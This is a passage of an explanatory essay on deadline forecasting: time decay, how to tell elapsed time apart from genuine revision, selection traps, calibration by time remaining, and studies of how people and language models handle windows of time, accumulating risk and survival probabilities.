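All these tests apply to one person's forecasts, and they show much less when different people make the predictions. Suppose each person has a date for AI that never changes, and these dates are spread evenly from 1970 to 2100. Suppose also that people publish a prediction only when their date is 10 to 30 years away, because a nearer date would look foolish and a more distant one wouldn't interest anyone. In 1980 the published dates would run from 1990 to 2010, and in 2000 they would run from 2010 to 2030. The median would be twenty years away both times, although nobody had changed their date.

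Something like this filter probably exists. AI Impacts (2015) describes how people who expect AI after the year under discussion may say nothing, so their predictions go unrecorded. The group's *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such effects make the median prediction less than a decade earlier. When the group compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates about ten years later. Optimists are also more likely to join the field, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* guesses that this may make predictions around two decades earlier. A constant bias of this kind makes every prediction too early, but the predicted dates recede only if the filter moves with the calendar, as it does in the example.

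The people in the collection also changed over time. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the predictions date from between 1971 and 1992. A trend line through the predictions would therefore mostly connect forecasts by different people.

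I. J. Good is one of the few people who made a series of forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 for machines that could take over the hardest problems of science, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994. The lack of such a machine by 1970 explains little of this shift, because his 1959 range only began in 1972. Either he had learned that the problem was harder than he thought, or he had a more demanding machine in mind.

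Surveys can separate the two cases by asking the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that did this with researchers who had answered an earlier survey about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time held views similar to those in the earlier survey, so comparing two separate samples would have missed the change. Few researchers answered both surveys, though, and the shift was not statistically significant.

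### When "twenty years" means "no known path"

In a 2016 review of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser explains the pattern more sympathetically. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years. Less than ten seems too soon when nobody can see a clear path to the technology, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless the forecaster can name a specific obstacle. From a chart of past predictions, he judged that the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year, staying 10 to 50 years away.

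This explains why people can repeat the same number without being foolish, but it also means that the number is little guide to the date. How informative it is depends on the width of the forecast behind it. Muehlhauser gave his own 70% range as roughly 10 to 120 years and called it unstable. If the other 30% is split equally between the two ends, the average hazard rate is 1.6% a year both in the first ten years and in the following 110, so he could repeat this forecast every year with little inconsistency. At that rate, the median is about 43 years and there is a 33% chance that seventy years pass without the event. A long wait would therefore discredit his forecast much less than one with a median of twenty years.

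A forecast with a firm range of 10 to 50 years should change as time passes without arrival. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance of arrival within that range, 10% before it and 10% after it. Suppose also that, within the range, each year has the same chance of arrival if it hasn't happened yet. After forty years without arrival, they should put the chance of arrival in the next ten years at 42%. Repeating the original forecast would put it at 10%.

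To find out which kind of forecast someone has, we can ask them for the chance that the event arrives within five years and the chance that it hasn't arrived within fifty. Under a constant hazard with a median of twenty years, the answers are 16% and 18%. A person who gives roughly these answers has a forecast that can stay the same for decades, at least until the long absence makes them doubt the hazard rate. A person who answers 1% and 5% has a reason to expect the event between those two dates, and their forecast should shorten as that period approaches.

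Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that long-range forecasts rarely state a degree of confidence and are often too vague to judge. When someone who sees no path to the technology says only "twenty years", it is best to treat that as a very wide forecast, with some probability on the next few years, some on the next century and some on never.

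## How can time decay be told from predictable revision?

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives fusion power a 10% chance of delivering electricity to a grid by 2028, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Two years later no plant has done so, and the forecaster now says 15% by 2030 and 58% by 2040. The forecaster has become more optimistic even though both numbers fell, because two years without a plant should have lowered them further.

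### Splitting a change in two

To see this, work out what the old forecast becomes if the only news is that the event hasn't happened. Let F₁ be the earlier cumulative distribution and t today's date. Given no event so far, the earlier forecast for a deadline x becomes

G(x) = (F₁(x) − F₁(t)) / (1 − F₁(t))

This is the period probability from today to x on the old curve. If F₂ is the new forecast, the total change is

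F₂(x) − F₁(x) = (G(x) − F₁(x)) + (F₂(x) − G(x))

The first bracket is the effect of elapsed time. The second is genuine revision, the part of the change that elapsed time does not account for. In the fusion example F₁(t) is 10%, which gives these results:

| Deadline | Old forecast | Old forecast after two empty years | New forecast | Elapsed time | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 11.1% | 15% | −8.9 points | +3.9 points |
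| 2040 | 60% | 55.6% | 58% | −4.4 points | +2.4 points |

The same split works for median dates. With a constant hazard between 2030 and 2040, the median moved from October 2037 to July 2038. Elapsed time alone would have moved it to April 2039, so revision made it about nine months earlier than that.

A quicker check is to compare the old and new probabilities for a future period, assuming the event hasn't happened before that period begins. The passage of time alone doesn't change this probability, so any change is genuine revision. The old forecast gave a 50% chance of a plant between 2031 and 2040 if there was none by the end of 2030, and the new one gives 50.6%. Nearly all of the new optimism is therefore about 2029 and 2030, and it also raises the forecast for 2040 because that deadline covers those two years.

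News should change a forecast, so genuine revision is not a fault. Revision is predictable, and therefore a fault, when the forecaster could have foreseen that the average change, across all outcomes including the event happening, would not be zero. Detecting this requires many forecasts, because a single change can't establish an average.

Researchers looking for insider trading on Polymarket make a similar distinction. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) scores how far a price moved towards the right answer before the event became public. In a deadline market, the price falls while traders wait for the event, so the raw score can be negative even when nobody traded on false information. The paper therefore subtracts the fall that a typical hazard rate would produce. Any remaining drift towards the outcome may mean that someone knew in advance, while drift away from it may mean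 that traders were misled or that the date of the event is wrong.

### What the split depends on

The formula requires F₁(t), the old probability that the event would have happened by now. A forecaster who gave only one deadline never stated this probability, so it has to be calculated from an assumed hazard, and the choice of hazard can determine whether the forecast was revised up or down. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within twelve months, and after six months without the event, gives it a 20% chance of happening by the same deadline. With a constant hazard, the forecast should have fallen to 16.3%, so 20% is an upward revision of 3.7 points. With the rising hazard from the earlier table of declines, it should have fallen only to 26.8%, so 20% is a downward revision of 6.8 points.

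Estimating the hazard from other events helps only if they are similar to the one being forecast. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) fitted one constant hazard to markets on regulatory decisions and found that the category mixed two kinds of event with different timing. The fitted rate matched neither, and the paper suggests separating announcements from formal decisions. Only one of the eighteen markets on Iran it examined met all the requirements of its method.

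The question must also stay the same. If the first forecast was about any electricity reaching a grid and the second was about a plant that makes a profit, the second bracket includes the effect of the new definition as well as any change in the forecaster's view. The simplest remedy is to ask the old question again alongside the new one.

Everyone must also agree that the event has not happened, which can be hard to establish. In a sample of 16 markets in the same study, a language model looked up when each event had occurred, and only 11 of the dates fell after the market had opened. For ceasefires or technical milestones, people may disagree for months about whether some development counts. A forecaster who thinks it probably did count isn't updating on the event's failure to occur.

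When forecasts come from a group, each member's curve needs to be corrected before the curves are averaged. For example, Ann assumes a constant hazard of 5% a year and Ben assumes 30%. After ten years without the event, neither has changed their mind, and their forecasts for the following ten years average 67.2%. Applying the formula to their averaged curve gives only 43.6%, because this counts the ten years without the event as evidence that Ann was right. An analyst who compared the two figures would mistake the difference of nearly 24 points for a genuine revision.

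### The selection trap

Suppose a forecaster perfectly forecasts 100 unrelated questions, each with a 30% chance of resolving Yes within a year at a constant hazard. On average, 70 resolve No, and the forecast on each of these declines gradually from 30% to zero. A researcher who looks only at these questions will conclude that the forecaster always starts too high and corrects slowly. But the forecasts on the other 30 end at 100%. The 70 falls of 30 points and the 30 net rises of 70 points cancel, so the expected change across all the questions is zero.

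The data can omit the rises even when it includes the Yes questions. If each question's record stops the day before the event, the last forecasts on the Yes questions average 16.8%, so forecasts on these questions also seem to have fallen, by about 13 points. The record has to include the jump to 100% when the event happens.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only on cases with a particular outcome can make the worse forecaster look better. They simulated a forecaster who made the best possible prediction of a quantity and an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to that prediction. Over all 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But among cases where the quantity was in its top 5%, the extremist's average error was smaller (1.16 against 1.35). Deadline questions have the same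 problem, because a forecaster who always says 0% looks best on questions that resolve No, and one who always says 100% looks best on those that resolve Yes.

Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. In *Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time*, Lin, Sheng and Goel (2021) took week-ahead forecasts that gave about a 35% chance of rain in Australian cities. On each later day, the average forecast was still about 35%, although individual forecasts swung much more in summer than in winter. The same comparison works for deadline questions, as long as each later day's average counts events that have already happened as 100%.

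Forecasts can have an average change of zero and still move too much or too little. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test for this, and *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains how to apply it to a set of forecasts. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. On average, a sound forecaster's movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. A question that starts at 30% has an initial uncertainty of 0.21 and ends with none, so its movement should average 0.21. With daily forecasts and a constant hazard, movement is below 0.001 on questions that resolve No and averages 0.70 on those that resolve Yes. Because 30% of the questions resolve Yes, the overall average is about 0.21. Someone who studied only the No questions would think that the forecaster hardly responded to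 evidence.

Another test plots each change against the forecast before it, and the line should be flat for a sound forecaster. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses both tests on language models and notes a problem with noisy answers. A random error in one forecast affects two consecutive changes in opposite directions. A forecast that is too high by accident will tend to drop next time, which looks like over-reaction even if the forecaster weighs evidence correctly.

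### A forecast left at 30%

A lazy forecaster might put 30% on a question and leave it there for eleven months, then cut it sharply in the last one. At the start and in the last month the number is right, so comparing the first forecast with the last one finds nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, check separately for each amount of time remaining how often the event went on to happen. Here is what that would show for 1,000 independent questions with a constant hazard:

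| Months left | Questions still open | Of these, later resolve Yes | Share resolving Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 9 | 915 | 215 | 23.5% |
| 6 | 837 | 137 | 16.3% |
| 3 | 765 | 65 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 721 | 21 | 2.9% |

With six months left, the lazy forecaster still gives 30% on 837 questions, but the event happens in only 16.3% of them. This makes the revisions predictable. The average forecast, counting events that have already happened as 100%, rises from 30% to almost 50% over the first eleven months, then falls back to 30% in the last month.

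Pooling all the months can completely hide the errors of a forecaster like this. Suppose another forecaster gives every question 18% each month, from the opening until a month before the deadline. If 18% of the pooled forecasts come true, this person looks perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts are 12 points too low at the opening and 15 points too high a month before the deadline.

A forecast may hardly move because the forecaster neglected to update it or because little change was warranted. In the debt-ceiling example from *Decay Functions*, a nearly flat forecast is right for most of the year. The check by time remaining can distinguish the two cases, because with a month left most such negotiations would still end in a deal.

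In real markets, calibration varies with the time remaining. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi and fitted a slope that equals 1 when prices match outcomes and exceeds 1 when prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. If there is no other bias, a slope of 1.32 means that a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 25%. Political contracts were worse, with a slope of 1.83 between a week and a month before closing. Weather contracts had a slope of 0.69 in the last hour, so their prices were too extreme. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that calibration in sports markets also changes over the life of a contract.

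Part of the pattern may arise because a trader's money stays locked up until the contract settles, which should make a long contract trade below its true probability. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates this discount from contracts that are almost sure to pay and adjusts other prices for it. If a near-certain contract with a year to run traded at 95 cents, for example, a price of 57 cents on another one-year contract would correspond to a probability of 60% (57 ÷ 95). The discount shrinks as settlement approaches, which pushes prices up and can hide some of their time decay.

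"Time remaining" has to mean the time until the deadline stated in the question. Several studies instead count back from the day the question closed, including *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* and a chart of Metaculus scores in *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. This causes no problem for election questions, which close on schedule, but a deadline question can close as soon as the event happens. One month before each question closed, the perfect forecaster's probabilities average 7%, but 28% of the questions resolve Yes, so even perfect forecasts appear far too low. This is the selection trap again, because any question that closed early must have resolved Yes.

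Accuracy scores need similar care. The perfect forecaster's expected Brier score improves from 0.21 with a year left to 0.028 with a month left, only because the remaining questions are easier. The Metaculus chart accounts for this by plotting the actual scores next to those that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have earned.

### How many questions are enough?

We can learn very little from one resolved question. Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance, it didn't happen by the deadline, and we wonder whether the right forecast was 10%. The chance of it not happening was 70% if the forecaster was right and 90% if the right forecast was 10%. If we had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right, we should now be 56% confident in the 10% forecast. The steady decline in the forecast before the deadline adds almost no evidence, since it would have looked much the same in both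 cases.

If the questions are independent, about 45 open questions six months before the deadline would be enough for the gap between 30% and 16.3% to reach two standard errors. But questions are often far from independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.1, 1,000 questions provide about as much evidence about average calibration as ten independent ones.

Deadline questions are especially likely to have related outcomes, because platforms list the same event with many deadlines. The question about a strike on Iran that Fan and colleagues examined had 63 deadlines, and a single strike settled all of them, so they were not 63 independent tests of the market. Questions on different subjects can also share a cause. For example, one war can affect oil prices, elections and ceasefires in the same month. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of a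 related problem in training, where early questions from a period can leak information about later ones.

When Le allowed for contracts about the same event moving together, roughly half of the variation in his slopes was noise, even with hundreds of millions of trades. His broad finding about political markets still held, but any single slope may be unreliable.

### Checks that need no outcome

A forecaster on a question about 2040 has to be judged before the answer is known. Some checks work immediately or after a short wait. They are listed here from most to least conclusive.

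| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Do probabilities rise, or at least stay level, with later deadlines? | At least one forecast is certainly wrong. |
| Does a stated conditional forecast match the one implied by the curve? | At least one forecast is certainly wrong, unless rounding explains the gap. |
| After an empty period with no other news, does the new forecast equal G? | The forecaster has made a mistake, or has changed their mind without saying why. |
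| Over many questions, is the average change zero, and does movement match the reduction in uncertainty? | The forecasts are probably biased or noisy, if the sample is large and varied enough. |
| Does the implied hazard jump about? | Ask the forecaster for a reason. |

The conditional check can expose neglect of time decay before any time has passed. In 2026, we can ask the fusion forecaster, "If there is no plant by the end of 2028, how likely is one by the end of 2030?" The answer should be 11.1%. A forecaster who repeats their 2030 figure of 20% implies a probability of 10% + 90% × 20%, or 28%, by 2030. Paleka and colleagues include the general form of this rule among their ten checks for language models.

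A forecaster can fail these checks slightly and still be useful. Paleka and colleagues point to an election model that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next. The checks over many questions need a record of which events have happened so far, but not the final outcomes. An odd hazard rate comes last among the checks because a court date or a hurricane season may fully explain it.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) ran a version of the ordering check on GPT-4, which strongly violated the required order on 16% of the questions about future quantities. The newest comparable result is in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with a web search tool. The model gave probabilities for sets of events in which one implies another, and its average violation was about 1.9 percentage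 points per neighbouring pair. The two results don't show how quickly models have improved on deadlines, because they use different measures and the newer questions include nested events of all kinds, such as winning an election by at least 1% or by at least 5%.

### Consistent and still wrong

A forecaster who assigns an event a hazard of 30% a year when the true rate is 3% can pass every check that works on a single question. The probabilities rise with the deadline, the conditional answers agree, the hazard is smooth, and the forecast falls correctly after each year without the event. Many such questions would eventually reveal the error, because too few events would happen. Some poor forecasters would still go undetected. Suppose that 30 of 100 events are bound to happen during the year and the other 70 are impossible. A forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each one 30% and lowers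 the forecasts correctly as time passes. These forecasts are calibrated at every amount of time remaining, but they don't help distinguish the events that will happen from those that can't.

Forcing forecasts to be consistent doesn't reliably make them better. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

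In their tests, this kind of minimal correction improved the Brier score by 2.8%. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts, it removed every violation, but its score got 4.0% worse. Their best method trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before adjusting them, which improved the score by 9.3% and cut ordering violations by 83%. But a version trained with no penalty for inconsistency was just as accurate, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from enforcing consistency. Paleka and colleagues had similarly found that adjusting older models' forecasts to remove contradictions didn't improve accuracy.

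## Do people adjust probabilities to the length of the window?

The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested whether forecasters account for how long an event has to happen. She asked one group how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and a separate group how likely it was to fall within six. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report the results in their book *Superforecasting* (2015).

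| Group | Within three months | Within six months | Six months, if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The superforecasters had earned that name in tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the United States intelligence community, in which thousands of people predicted world events. Each year the organisers gave the title to the top 2% and put them together in teams (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *How generalizable is good judgment*).

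Taken together, the regular forecasters' answers make little sense. They imply that the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months. If it survived, its chance of falling in the next three was only 1.7%. The superforecasters' answers imply a 15% chance for the first three months and, if the regime survived, 10.6% for the next three.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, had predicted that the length of the window would make no difference. He expected forecasters to weigh the arguments for and against the regime's survival, find them about equal, and turn that impression into a probability without considering the time frame. He had seen people ignore quantity in a similar way in studies of migratory birds, where they offered to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

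In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) compares the Assad result to a question about floods. Some people judge the chance that a flood kills at least 1,000 people in North America within thirty years. Others judge the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake that breaks a dam. The second flood can't be more likely than the first, but it makes a better story, and people who see only one version may rate the second one higher. Similarly, a six-month window includes a three-month window, but a forecaster who sees only one of them isn't reminded of the other.

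### How much should a longer window add?

The constant-hazard figures in the table are a benchmark, and a forecaster could have good reasons to depart from them. For example, a regime in an acute crisis may be in most danger at the start and become safer if it survives. The superforecasters' answers imply that the hazard rate falls by about a third after three months, which is plausible. The regular forecasters' answers imply that it falls to about a thirtieth of its earlier level, which would make sense for a regime facing one decisive battle in the next few weeks, but not for a civil war with no obvious turning point.

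Averaging can also shrink the gap, as it did for Ann and Ben, who each assumed a constant hazard but disagreed about how high it was. In such a group, someone who gives p for three months should give 2p − p² for six. If m is the group's average three-month forecast and v is the variance (the average squared distance of the forecasts from m), then

average six-month forecast = 2m − m² − v

So the more the members disagree, the less the second three months seem to add. This formula gives the superforecasters' 24% if their three-month forecasts had a standard deviation of 19 points. That is a lot for an average of 15%, but even half as much variance would explain half the shortfall. Disagreement can't explain the regular forecasters' answers, because their standard deviation would have to be 48 points. The largest possible value with an average of 40% is 49, so nearly everyone would have had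 to answer close to 0% or 100%.

Tetlock and Gardner don't say how many people answered each question, how widely the answers varied, or whether the figures are means or medians. If they are medians, disagreement doesn't shrink the gap. Tetlock told his class that the comparison was between six and twelve months, but the book gives three and six. Mellers ran several studies, so there may have been more than one version.

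The Assad result is also extreme. In the other comparisons from the same research, regular forecasters did adjust, but too little. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers and colleagues take the published evidence to show that superforecasters had learned to fit their probabilities to the region, period or quantity in a question. They also list other advantages of the superforecasters, who scored higher on intelligence tests, updated more often, and worked in teams that shared information. So the Assad test shows that some people allow for the window much better than others, but it can't show which of these differences is responsible.

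The regular forecasters' probabilities were 25 points higher than the superforecasters' for the three-month window, but only 17 points higher for the six-month window. Their mistake may therefore have been overestimating the short window rather than underestimating the long one.

### Living to 75 and living to 85

A much larger body of answers comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992. Respondents in their fifties and early sixties give the chance that they will live to 75 and the chance that they will live to 85. For people over 70, the target age rises with their own age. Subtracting an answer from 100% gives the person's probability of dying before the target age, which is a deadline forecast.

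The answers help predict who survives. Hurd and McGarry (2002), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, followed the same people from one interview to the next. People changed their answers when they learned something new, such as that they had a disease. Those who survived to the later interview had originally given survival chances about 50% higher than those who died. An answer one percentage point higher went with a 0.016-point higher chance of surviving the two years between interviews. Two people whose answers were 50 points apart would therefore differ by 0.8 points in their chance of dying, which is nearly half the average risk, since only about 1.7% of the group died.

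*Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (2007) compared respondents' answers with life tables, which record how many people die at each age. Many respondents failed to allow for the rise in yearly death rates as people get older. In an invented example, a 60-year-old gives a 68% chance of reaching 75 and a 47% chance of reaching 85. These answers imply a hazard rate of 2.6% a year up to 75 and 3.7% a year from 75 to 85, an increase of a little under half. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, so the second rate should be almost three times the first. Economists call this error flatness bias, because the survival curve implied by the answers falls too gently at the ages where it should be steepest.

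The later, published version of this work used fifteen years of interviews and checked the forecasts against who had died. Across a wide range of ages, predictions of death rates based on people's own answers were substantially less accurate than predictions from life tables. The paper estimated that only about a third of the variation in answers around the life-table figures reflected real differences in people's chances of survival, and that the rest was error.

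This doesn't contradict Hurd and McGarry. A life table gives every woman of 62 the same chance of survival, so it can't show which of them are more likely to die, but their own answers can. The answers are better for sorting people of the same age and sex by risk, while the table is better for estimating how much riskier the years after 75 are than the years before.

The 2007 paper raises the possibility that the wording of the questions caused some of the bias, and wording does affect the answers. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some people for the chance that they would live to a given age and others for the chance that they would die by it. The two chances must add up to 100%, so both wordings should imply similar life expectancies, but the "live to" answers implied life expectancies seven to nine years longer.

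### Risks that add up

In the Assad test and the survival surveys, forecasters had to supply every probability themselves. Experiments on accumulating risk are easier because participants are given the risk for one short period or one attempt and only have to judge how it builds up.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people a choice of bets on drawing marbles from bags. One bet won if a single draw from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Another won if at least one of seven draws was red, from a bag that was only 10% red, with the marble going back in each time. The chance of that is

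1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

Most people preferred the single draw. But they also preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to the same single draw. Drawing seven reds in a row is equivalent to surviving seven periods with a 10% risk in each. People overestimated the chance of survival and underestimated the accumulated risk by enough to choose the worse bet both times. The usual explanation is that they start from the figure for one draw, 10% or 90%, and adjust it too little.

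Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) found a similar error with more serious consequences in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*. They asked young adults to judge the chance of pregnancy over longer and longer periods of using a contraceptive. Many did not recognise that the chance rises with time, and those who did tended to underestimate the rise. If 5% of couples using a method conceive each year, and the risk stays the same, 40% will have conceived within ten years. A couple who took 5% as their total risk for the whole ten years would greatly underestimate it.

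In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) gave some students the risks of a single car trip and others the already calculated risks over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips. A single trip in the United States then carried about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. Over a lifetime, the chance of death was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%.

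| Response | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to use seat belts more | under 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

Both groups had received the same information, apart from the number of trips in a lifetime. If the students given single-trip figures had worked out the lifetime risk, the two groups should have responded alike. The students only stated their intentions, and people who say they will wear a seat belt may not do it. But the result is clear enough evidence that most people don't work out the long-term risk from a small repeated one unless somebody does it for them.

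### An easier question, a hard sum, or "don't know"?

Kahneman explains the Assad result by saying that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When asked whether the regime will fall within three months, they judge how shaky it looks. This explains well why two groups gave 40% and 41%. It explains the marbles result less well, because that question gives the number of draws and the chance on each one, and there are no competing arguments to weigh instead.

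Difficulty with arithmetic explains the marble answers better. Few people can work out 0.9⁷ in their heads, and adding up the risks gives 70%, which is also wrong. But poor arithmetic should produce answers that move in the right direction by the wrong amount, and it takes no multiplication to see that doubling the time an unstable regime has to fall should add more than one point. A different mistake probably explains the Assad answers, and the two can easily occur together. A forecaster could ignore the window when they see one question, then notice it when they see two and still get the size of the difference wrong.

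The remaining explanation is that some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea. These answers stay the same whatever the length of the window, so they pull the averages for short and long windows towards each other. Suppose a share of the regular forecasters said 50% whichever question they got, while the rest assumed a constant hazard and all agreed on it. The averages would then be 40% and 41% only if 78% of the forecasters said 50% and the others gave about 5% for three months. That share is too high to be believable as the whole explanation for the Assad forecasts.

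For the survival answers, much smaller numbers are enough. Suppose two thirds of a group of 60-year-olds give sensible answers, 77% for reaching 75 and 45% for reaching 85, and the other third say 50% to both. The averages are 68% and 47%, the same as in the earlier example of a survival curve that was too flat. The sensible answers imply a hazard rate that triples after 75, while the averages imply one that rises by a little under half. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that people don't understand ageing, even though most of this group do.

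So averages alone aren't enough to diagnose the error. Individual answers help, since a person who says 50% for both ages has implied that they can't die between 75 and 85. It also helps to ask people who say 50% whether they mean an even chance or are just unsure. The Health and Retirement Study later added a follow-up question like this, and many people said they were unsure.

### What people do as time passes

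A forecaster might handle long and short windows correctly on a single day and still fail to lower a forecast as its deadline approaches. The Health and Retirement Study can also test this, because it asks the same people the same question as they age. Someone who was 55 at one interview and is 61 at a later one has survived six of the years in which they might have died, so time decay should have lowered their forecast of dying before 75.

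The survivors' average forecast of reaching a given age should rise over time, even if some of them get bad news about their health. Suppose a group gives itself an average 70% chance of reaching 75, and 8% of its members die before a later interview. Everyone who will reach 75 is among the remaining 92%, so if the original forecast was right, the survivors' average should now be 70/92, or about 76%. Those who have fallen ill should give a lower chance than before, but the increases among the others should more than offset this.

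| Target age | Rise per year of ageing, from life tables | Change per year of ageing, in people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.88 points | −0.07 points |
| 85 | +0.60 points | −0.07 points |

These figures compare each person only with their own earlier answers. Over ten years, the average chance people gave of reaching 75 should have risen by almost nine points, but it fell by less than one. People who always say 50% can't account for this, because if a third of respondents did so and the rest updated correctly, the average answer would still rise by 0.58 points a year.

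Most people probably don't think of having lived another year as a reason to change their estimate. This would be the same mistake the students in the desk problem made when they kept the letter's chance at 80% however many empty drawers they had opened. People might instead start out too hopeful about their seventies and lower their expectations as they watch friends and relatives die, which could cancel the rise that should come from surviving. That seems less likely, because the correction would have to cancel the rise almost exactly at both target ages.

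People seem to do much better when the question is about a total duration. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) told people how long something had lasted so far, such as a man's life, a film or a wait on the telephone, and asked how long it would last altogether. They compared the median answers with the best predictions possible from the real distributions of such durations.

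People's median predictions were close to the best ones for several kinds of duration. They predicted about the same lifespan, somewhere in the seventies, for an 18-year-old and a 39-year-old, and a few more years of life for a man of 83. For time on hold, the predicted total grew roughly in proportion to the wait so far, so the longer someone had waited, the more waiting people expected. Both patterns are right, because lifespans cluster around a typical value, while telephone waits have no typical value and are occasionally very long. People did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, which they overestimated, presumably because they knew little about them.

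These are medians over many people, and a good median can come from poor individual answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that the results could arise even if each person remembered only two examples, such as the running times of two films, and based a guess on those. That account fitted the spread of the answers better than one in which everybody knew the true distribution. So the experiment is good evidence that a crowd can use elapsed time sensibly, but weaker evidence that an individual can.

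McGuire and Kable (2013), in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, applied the same idea to giving up. In several everyday settings, the longer people had waited, the longer they expected the remaining wait to be. Someone who believes this can reasonably wait for a while and then leave, even though the reward was worth waiting for at the start. A child who holds out for a second marshmallow and then eats the first may therefore have judged that the adult wasn't coming back soon. In an earlier experiment by McGuire and Kable, people learned the right policy from experience. They learned to keep waiting when the delays were spread evenly up to a short limit, and to quit early when most delays were short but a few were very long.

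The contrast with the survival answers may come from the form of the question. A caller on hold is aware of how long they have waited and has experienced many such waits. A survival question asks for the percentage chance of reaching a given age, without mentioning that the respondent is six years closer to that age than when they first answered. People may also predict a longer remaining wait but fail to lower the chance that it ends by a fixed deadline, since the two answers use the same information in different ways. These experiments asked only for the wait, so they did not test this possibility.

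### Deadlines on forecasting sites

Forecasters on public sites can see a question's deadline and return to the question whenever they like. The public site Good Judgment Open asked whether the Venezuelan authorities would detain or arrest the opposition leader Juan Guaidó before January 1, 2021. The question opened about a year after the authorities had last arrested him, on January 13, 2019.

Laplace's rule gives a simple benchmark. Counting in months, about twelve had passed since the last arrest and twelve remained, so the chance of another arrest was 12/25, or 48%. Each further month without an arrest lowers that chance by four percentage points, in a straight line to zero. The site's actual forecast fell more slowly than this, and in jumps.

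The jumps probably occur because people return to the question at intervals and lower their forecasts by several weeks' decay at once. The slow fall is harder to interpret, because forecasters may have neglected the calendar or may have thought that an arrest was becoming more likely as the political conflict went on. The benchmark also depends on where the count begins. Starting just before the arrest instead of just after it would put one event in the record and raise the estimate. A single question isn't enough to establish whether a site's users are slow to update their forecasts.

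An analysis of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus checked whether a rise in the median forecast on one day tended to be followed by another rise the next day, as would happen if users took in news too slowly. Overall, the forecast was more likely to fall after a rise, probably because the median is noisy on questions with few forecasters. On questions with many forecasters, the median showed a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 between successive days' changes. The analyst estimated that figure by eye and was not fully convinced that the tendency existed.

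This is mildly encouraging about how Metaculus users respond to news, but it is very little evidence about whether they adjust their forecasts correctly when time passes and nothing happens. A crowd could put 30% on every question, leave it there for eleven months and then cut it in the last one. With six months left, its forecast would be nearly twice what it should be, but a correlation would barely detect the error because the forecast doesn't change on almost any day. To find that mistake, an analyst would have to separate out the deadline questions and compare forecasts with outcomes at each amount of time remaining.

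### What training and better questions can do

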